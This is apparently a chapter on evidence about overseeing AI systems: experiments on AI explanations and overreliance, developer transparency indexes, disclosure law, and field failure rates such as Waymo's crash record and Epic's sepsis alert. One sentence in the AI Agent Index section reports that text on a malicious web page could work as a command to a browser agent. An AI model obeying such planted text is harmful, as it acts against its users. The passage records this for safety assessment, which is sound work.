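Most people who work with AI never see the whole model, but they may see an explanation for each answer. Bansal and colleagues studied these explanations in an experiment with three tasks and an AI about as accurate as the participants. In two of the tasks, people decided whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the AI highlighted the words or sentences behind its answer. In the third, they answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, and the explanations for the AI's answers were arguments written by a person. Each version of the experiment had about 100 participants.

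| Task | Accuracy of the AI alone | Gain from AI advice with a confidence score, relative to people alone | Effect of explaining the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | About 9% | People did worse |
| Book reviews | 84% | 2.2% | People did about 5% better |
| Law school questions | 65% | 20.1% | People did worse |

In all three tasks, people with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the clerk in the refund example.

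Book reviews were the exception. The AI made most of its mistakes on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have noticed these mistakes and started to trust the AI less. One wrote that he stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers.

In a sample of participants who saw explanations, 29 (9%) said they used the highlights to read faster, while only 17 (5%) said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Explanations can do little to help people catch errors if so few use them this way.

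Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more careful by having the AI give reasons for its two most likely answers, instead of one, when it was less confident than usual. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer, and this method gives no warning when the AI is confident and wrong.

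Experts have a better chance of recognising a bad reason, but there is little good evidence about them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was about seven of 875 readings and was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in this order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

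Another of the eight studies tested three types of explanation on 118 non-experts. One type showed how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, and it did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But a hospital should not choose a type of explanation because doctors trust it more, since more trust makes them less likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

### Are people and AI better together?

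A single experiment's result may depend on an unusual task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average results in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
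| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. In their example, the same kind of AI helped people with two tasks and was 73% accurate at both. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When recognising fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

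Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the results. This is weaker evidence than a trial that varied only the explanation would provide, because the analysis mostly compares experiments that differ in many other ways, which could hide a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations may work with some types of AI and not others, but they had too few studies to test this.

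These averages are not enough to decide whether a person should supervise an AI, because overall accuracy counts a needless stop of the truck as equally bad as a missed person. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medicine and bail decisions, where including people can be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

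Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found no benefit from AI explanations because the explanations saved people no work. A participant who has to read a whole passage to check the AI's argument about it could answer the question herself with about the same effort. Accepting the AI's answer is much easier than either. If they are right, people will check more often when checking takes less effort than doing the task, and when a correct answer is worth more to them.

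The test used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one exit and was wrong 20% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones (50 by 50 squares). The published estimate appears to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in large mazes were nearly six times higher without the route, with a plausible range of about 2.4 to 16 times. In an additional analysis, people shown the route were also more accurate overall in the large mazes.

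The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants received the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right". They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the route on the maze, and about as many as people who had no explanation.

In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the participants accepted a wrong exit, but there were only 15 of them, and they saw about 45 wrong suggestions in total. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of accepting them could still be nearly 7%.

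In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The highlighted route again reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking.

This is good evidence that explanations can help people catch errors, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. People can confirm that the exit is right by checking that the route reaches it without crossing a wall, and they know something is wrong if the route does cross one. Most explanations prove much less. A heat map can show that a person's outline influenced the truck's network, but a supervisor can't tell from it whether the network measured the distance correctly. The AI in the experiment was also simulated, and the researchers made sure its route always exposed its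 errors. A real system might give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, or one unrelated to how it reached the answer.

Engineers could likewise look for explanations that are easy to check. If the truck reports that the aisle is clear, a supervisor could check this more quickly from a live picture than from a list of the features that influenced the network. If the airline's agent refuses a refund and gives the reason that the ticket was non-refundable, it could link to the line in the booking that shows this. The clerk could then confirm in a few seconds that the ticket was non-refundable, but not that this was why the agent refused.

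Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study found that such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. People performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that asked staff which design they preferred might choose a poor one.

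### Do language models change the picture?

Most of these experiments used classifiers or simple formulas, with highlighted words or images as explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied how people without medical training understand radiology reports, and warns that its results may not apply to systems such as ChatGPT. The study's explanations were ranked lists of words, whereas a chatbot can answer questions about its reasons, and its explanations can change during a conversation.

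Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the first figure may be too high.

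Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), unlike in the 2024 analysis. This could mean that language models give more useful explanations, but it does not show that people catch more errors. A clerk who accepts every answer from an AI that outperforms her will also do better than she would alone. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to report separately what people did when the AI was wrong.

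The link may also have other causes, because experiments with explanations differed from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat the result as an idea for future experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. When a second AI model checked samples of their work, it agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in 30 papers, but the researchers' own checks were small.

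Some of the seed studies came from reviews of clinical medicine and software development, but the pooled result does not show whether explanations help doctors or programmers in particular. The argument about the effort of checking suggests that this depends on the explanation. A programmer can check an AI's claim to have fixed a bug by running a test that failed before, which is easy if the test already exists. A doctor can quickly look up a laboratory value that an AI quotes from a patient's record. A long argument about an unfamiliar system or a rare disease is harder for either of them to check, and might persuade them anyway if it is fluent.

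Dividing the work may be more promising than asking people to check everything. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results compared with the better of the two alone (p = 0.031). This finding is also exploratory. In the warehouse, the truck could stop on its own and a person could decide when it may start again, so that each does what it is good at.

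### From short experiments to real work

Some studies cannot test whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all the advice would have had a perfect score.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which the researchers made the explanations wrong by shuffling the reasons for the AI's insulin doses, without telling the clinicians. This can show whether clinicians pay attention to the reasons, but not whether correct reasons help them notice a dangerous dose. The test also covered only ten cases, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

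Even in well-designed experiments, the AI makes far more errors than most people meet at work. It was wrong 16–35% of the time in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and 20% of the time in the mazes. Researchers need many errors to get a clear result. If 100 people each judge 50 reviews and the AI is wrong 16% of the time, they see 800 wrong answers in total, but they would see only about five if the AI were wrong once in a thousand reviews.

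A truck supervisor might go months without seeing an error and could easily stop checking, as the safety driver of an automated test car did before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. An explanation that helps people catch frequent errors in a 20-minute session might not help someone who no longer reads it.

The low stakes may have the opposite effect. Many participants received a flat payment, so they lost no money by accepting a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. A supervisor whose mistake could injure a colleague has a much stronger reason to check. Trained operators may also recognise errors that an online participant would miss. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online platforms for small paid tasks benefited less from AI than other participants did.

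These experiments can't show how the differences balance out in a particular warehouse. The manufacturer could find out by occasionally showing supervisors, during their normal work, a recorded scene in which the truck's judgement is known to be wrong, with the truck locked so that nobody is at risk. If the supervisors rejected 60 such judgements in a row, the 3/n rule would support a claim that they miss at most about 5% of errors of that kind. The manufacturer could also run the test with and without the on-screen explanation to see whether it helps.

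## Audits of what AI developers disclose

The truck's manufacturer can test its own supervisors, but customers and regulators learn the results only if the manufacturer discloses them. Since 2023, researchers have audited how much AI developers disclose. Most of these audits cover foundation models, the large general models that many other products are built on. The audits measure what companies publish, not how safe their models are.

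### How researchers score transparency

Researchers write a list of yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and decide what a company has to disclose to earn the point for each one. The score is the share of points the company earns. Every indicator counts the same, so disclosing how much water was used in training adds as much to the score as disclosing the results of a risk evaluation.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, used 100 indicators. Of these, 34 were about the resources that go into a model, such as training data, 30 were about the model and its risks, and 36 were about its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports on the indicators, and the researchers searched public sources for six others. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. (If both had handed out points at random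 at the average rate, they would have agreed about 52% of the time.)

The companies could then correct the draft or disclose more. Scores rose by almost ten points on average at this stage, so a company that doesn't reply can seem more secretive than it is.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the scoring for each company. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes this indicator for OpenAI's o3 model:

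| Step | Indicator 40, "Specialized access" |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the developer disclose whether it gives anyone special access to the model, such as early access? |
| Rule for the point | The developer must also give the number of users with such access in academia, industry, non-profits and governments |
| OpenAI's disclosure | It gave early versions to government institutes in the US and UK, and to other outside assessors, to test for dangerous capabilities |
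| Scorers' reason | These may not be all the organisations with access, and OpenAI gives no totals |
| Score | 0 |

OpenAI got a point for publishing capability tests because the rule for that indicator accepts incomplete results. A safety engineer would probably learn more from the names of the outside testers than from the missing totals. The names also helped OpenAI earn a point on a separate indicator about who evaluates the model's risks. A developer can therefore score zero on an indicator either because it disclosed nothing or because it disclosed something fairly useful that didn't meet the whole rule.

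### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The latest edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69 out of 100 and the median was 35.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Highest | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 |
| Middle | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 |
| Lowest | Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |

(The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one place, but only the scores in the table fit the average.)

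Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024. Most of that decrease comes from a change in which companies were scored. Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points on average, while the four new companies averaged 21.5.

Even the six points are uncertain, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 and reworked the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, which probably lowered their scores.

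Some companies did become less open. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither disclosed this information in 2025. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4. By contrast, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, despite the stricter rules.

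For safety, the individual indicators are more informative than the totals.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| A list of the safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| The level of risk it would consider unacceptable | 7 |
| The outside organisations it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
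| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of safeguards | 0 |
| How much the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |

Most companies name the risks they considered, but few show how their model performed on them. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could help a customer sue. The overlap between training and test data, shown in the last row, affects every other test result because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Without knowing the overlap, outsiders can't tell how much of a score to discount.

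### The AI Agent Index

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including eight about safety and social impact. For these eight, they found no public information in 135 of 240 cases (56%).

Only four agents had a system card, a report on a system's tests and safeguards, written for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies counts only two.) The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Nine agents had published capability scores. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found the same imbalance between capability and safety reporting.

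Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The model developers' safety reports, which a vendor could point its customers to, do not cover the vendor's own tools and permissions. If an airline's agent can pay refunds of any size, the airline needs to know how often the agent pays the wrong amount, which the model's developer has never tested.

The missing information matters most for agents that act with little supervision. Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, gives users little chance to intervene once it starts a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet. Security researchers had shown that text on a malicious web page could work as a command to the agent.

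A blank entry means the researchers found no public information, so the developer may have run tests and kept the results private. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

### Which documents let outsiders check a safety claim

| Document | What it contains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A short description of a model, its intended uses and its test results | Whether the results can be repeated, if the model and the test are available |
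| System card | A longer report on a model or product, including its safeguards and risk tests | The same, and whether outside testers agree with the developer |
| Safety framework | The risks a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them | Whether the developer keeps its promises |
| Incident report | What went wrong and what harm it did | Whether a claim of safety has already proved false |

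A system card is the most useful type of disclosure for checking a claim, but only if the developer also releases the test's code and prompts or gives independent testers access. Many disclosures come with neither. HubSpot, which sells business software, says that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it gives no methods or results, so customers have no way to find out whether the agents passed.

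Safety frameworks mostly describe procedures. METR's (2025) model framework for developers, based mainly on an EU code of practice, has sections on how to identify risks, analyse them and decide which to accept. Outsiders can use such a document to check whether a company does what it said it would. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. Reviewers could see the changes because the earlier commitments were public, but publication had not prevented the companies from making them.

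Incident reports can disprove a claim that a system is safe, but they can't confirm it. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). More people used AI in 2025, and more may have reported problems, so the increase does not show that the systems became less safe. A report can also omit the most important fact, as Cruise's report to regulators about a robotaxi crash did.

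### What the law requires

While Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, Article 53 covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. The provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- inform businesses that build products on the model about its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
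- publish a summary of the training data.

The first two duties do not apply to most open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them and report serious incidents to regulators. The public therefore sees little of this information apart from the training summary.

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. By the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed all of it and xAI had signed part. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation.

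In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries of their training data. Four of the five summaries the researchers could find were good enough, including some from small open-source teams, so publishing an adequate summary is clearly feasible. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began, but this extension does not cover newer models. Regulators could not impose fines until August 2026, so the March findings are weak evidence of how companies behave when breaking the rule is expensive.

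California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to disclose more about safety. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of any outside evaluators' role. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, so a company can comply fully with the law even if its framework tolerates a lot of risk.

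### Does disclosure reduce harm?

Neither index shows whether developers that disclose more cause less harm, because both count disclosures without comparing them with injuries or losses. Such a comparison would be difficult because developers differ in other ways. IBM has the highest score, but it sells fairly small models to businesses, while OpenAI's models are more capable and have far more users. If IBM's models caused less harm, its openness might not be the reason.

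The agent index has some data on incidents, but they show no clear relationship with disclosure. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and it was also one of eight agents with known security incidents or concerns. Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in just one field, but only Manus was among the agents with known incidents or concerns. Security researchers also find more problems in the products they examine most.

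There is better evidence that audits make companies disclose more, at least for a while. In the 2024 transparency index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, partly because the researchers had asked.

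Disclosure can reduce harm only if someone acts on it. A customer might avoid a use for which the agent tested badly, or a regulator might order a repair, as happens with medical device recalls. Researchers could use the new laws to test whether disclosure reduces harm from AI, but a duty to report incidents will increase the number of reports even if harm falls. They would need a measure that does not depend on the duty, such as insurance claims from before and after it began.

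### Security, overload and paperwork

Companies often argue that disclosure helps attackers. Google told Wan and colleagues that naming its data sources could let someone plant harmful material in them. It also said that figures for computing power and model size, combined with other details, could help attackers work out how its models are built.

This argument is strongest for information that an attacker could use directly, such as exactly which steps in making a pathogen a model can help with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a compromise in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Developers would publish some results of biological safety tests, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private. The public would then have to rely on the experts' word about the results shared with them, and would learn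 nothing about those kept private.

The security argument for secrecy is much weaker for most of the missing items. A company can name its outside testers without helping anyone attack the model. Eight companies, including Google, already describe how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think this level of detail does little or no harm to security. Companies also often keep information secret for commercial reasons. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

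Business customers might read long reports, despite the objection that nobody does. An airline pays for its AI agent's mistakes, so it might read the system card, even though few passengers would before asking the agent for a refund. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risk. Developers can write a detailed report for these readers and a one-page summary for everyone else.

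The hardest objection to answer is that companies earn points for paperwork. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. The gap was smaller, at 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that anyone could check from public material, so part of the difference probably reflects effort spent on the report. A company can even earn a point by admitting that it does not, for example, give researchers free use of its model. That is reasonable in a measure of transparency, but it means that a company can raise its score without changing its product. Staufer and colleagues see a mild form of safetywashing in agent developers who publish general principles and leave out most of the evidence.

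Auditors can reduce this problem by asking for evidence that others can test. Wan and colleagues now award the point for a repeatable risk evaluation only if the company releases the code and prompts. An airline could then connect its own tools to the agent it plans to buy, run those prompts, and compare the failure rate with the published one.

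## Failure rates of AI systems in use

Before buying an AI agent, an airline can only test it with prompts chosen in advance. Once the agent is in service, the airline can count how often it fails in situations that customers create, including ones no tester thought of. Records of failures in use also include actual harm. For example, they can include injuries, whereas a test of an image-recognition system would measure how often it misses a person in an image.

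A count of failures means little unless readers know how much the system was used. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that were serious enough for a police report. Zoox's cars may have been safer or may have driven less, but outsiders can't tell which because neither company published its mileage.

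### Comparing two failure rates

Researchers compare two failure rates by dividing one by the other:

rate ratio = (crashes A / miles A) / (crashes B / miles B)

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage. IIHS counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile.

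Some of that difference could be luck. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from the rate ratio divided by k to the rate ratio multiplied by k, where

k = e^(1.96 × √(1/crashes A + 1/crashes B))

Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years, so they had roughly 900,000 crashes, which makes the second fraction almost zero. With 64 Waymo crashes, k is 1.28 and the interval is 0.25 to 0.40. The third row of the table uses the actual data, and the other rows show how the interval would change if Waymo had crashed at the same rate over a shorter or longer distance.

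| Driverless miles | Crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million | 4 | 0.32 | 0.12–0.84 |
| 12.5 million | 16 | 0.32 | 0.19–0.51 |
| 50 million | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| 200 million | 256 | 0.32 | 0.28–0.36 |

Four times as many crashes make the interval about half as wide. (The formula is rough when there are only a few crashes.)

Waymo's 64 crashes are enough to rule out luck as the explanation for a difference this big. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that Waymo's numbers are tiny compared with 24 million crashes by human drivers, but a large comparison group does not weaken the result, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 64 crashes. However, the interval accounts only for luck. If the researchers compared Waymo with the wrong drivers, more miles would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

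### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model's scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the study's main results as a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. The model therefore missed about 1,700 of the stays with sepsis, and about seven in eight of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

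Epic's sepsis model had a 0.63 chance of scoring a patient with sepsis above one without it, a measure called discrimination. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model's margin over guessing was at most half of what Epic had reported.

*Transforming sepsis management* reports about 109 alerts per true case if staff reassess a patient at every alert and look for sepsis in the next four hours. This is compatible with a precision of 12% because the precision counts each hospital stay only once.

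Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and those from outside studies. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. Results also varied between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, discrimination in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

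Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had just switched versions. The old model kept running silently, so both versions scored patients at the same hospitals over the same period. For each health system, the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of cases.

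| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision when catching 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, and this time the outside results were in line with Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86). But staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The right threshold also ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected.

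The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, when the new version gives no reliable score without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all cases, so the alert would have caught only about 42% of the total.

Alerts can also inflate a system's measured accuracy. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to order both. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed the same after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

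### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with a benchmark based on police reports about passenger vehicles in the same areas. The counts and intervals in this table are calculated from Waymo's published differences, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the benchmark.

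| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.15 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.23 |

These figures are Waymo's own, but the company uses methods from its researchers' peer-reviewed work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) analysed 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction relative to human drivers, at 96% (confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type was significantly more common than among human drivers.

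In the newer company data, rear-end crashes fell by only 48% and account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes. IIHS's own study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. Many of the remaining crashes are therefore probably other drivers hitting Waymo's cars, which better software can only partly prevent.

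The IIHS study is the best check on Waymo's analysis because IIHS classified the crashes itself, although it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. For all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few miles.

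### Objections to the comparison with human drivers

The human benchmark for Waymo's cars includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study of insurance claims that accounted for the older cars by also comparing Waymo with drivers of the latest models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models. No similar figure exists for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than average traffic, but it doesn't show how they compare with a careful driver.

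The benchmark also has to count the same thing as the figure it is compared with. US drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the company look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

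Crash rates also vary widely with where people drive. Human drivers are in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in the San Francisco one. Waymo therefore gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

Weather is harder to account for. None of these cities gets much snow, so the record contains no evidence about it. A robotaxi company can also suspend service in a storm while human drivers stay on the road, and the human drivers' crashes then count in the benchmark. Waymo tightened its weather limits in 2026 after a fault that could let its cars drive into standing water on faster roads, according to a recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. Another NHTSA notice concerns Waymo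 cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Its benchmark covers only surface streets.

Minor crashes distort the comparison in the other direction. Until the reporting rules changed in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo has reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. IIHS instead read the reports of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that it judged a reasonable person would have reported, so another team might get a figure somewhat different from 68%.

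Software updates make this record weaker evidence, as they do a test record, because the current version has driven only the most recent of the 271 million miles. Waymo responds that a good record builds confidence in its process for approving each new version. The record is reasonable evidence about a typical release, but a single release can still introduce a new fault.

Waymo's record is too short to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Its cars have driven nearly 275 million miles, the distance they would have to cover without a death to show that they match human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars were half as deadly, the expected difference would be one or two deaths, which could easily be due to chance. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, which are common enough to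 compare.

### Robotaxis that passed school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software and this feature together caused cars that had stopped for a school bus to wrongly classify themselves as blocking it and drive on while its stop arm was still out.

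NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation in October after media reports. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and declared a recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Because the incidents involved no crashes, they did not raise Waymo's crash rate, and the crash statistics would not have revealed the problem.

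The violations continued after the update. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine more in Atlanta. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. That rough figure covers the whole country, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for Austin.

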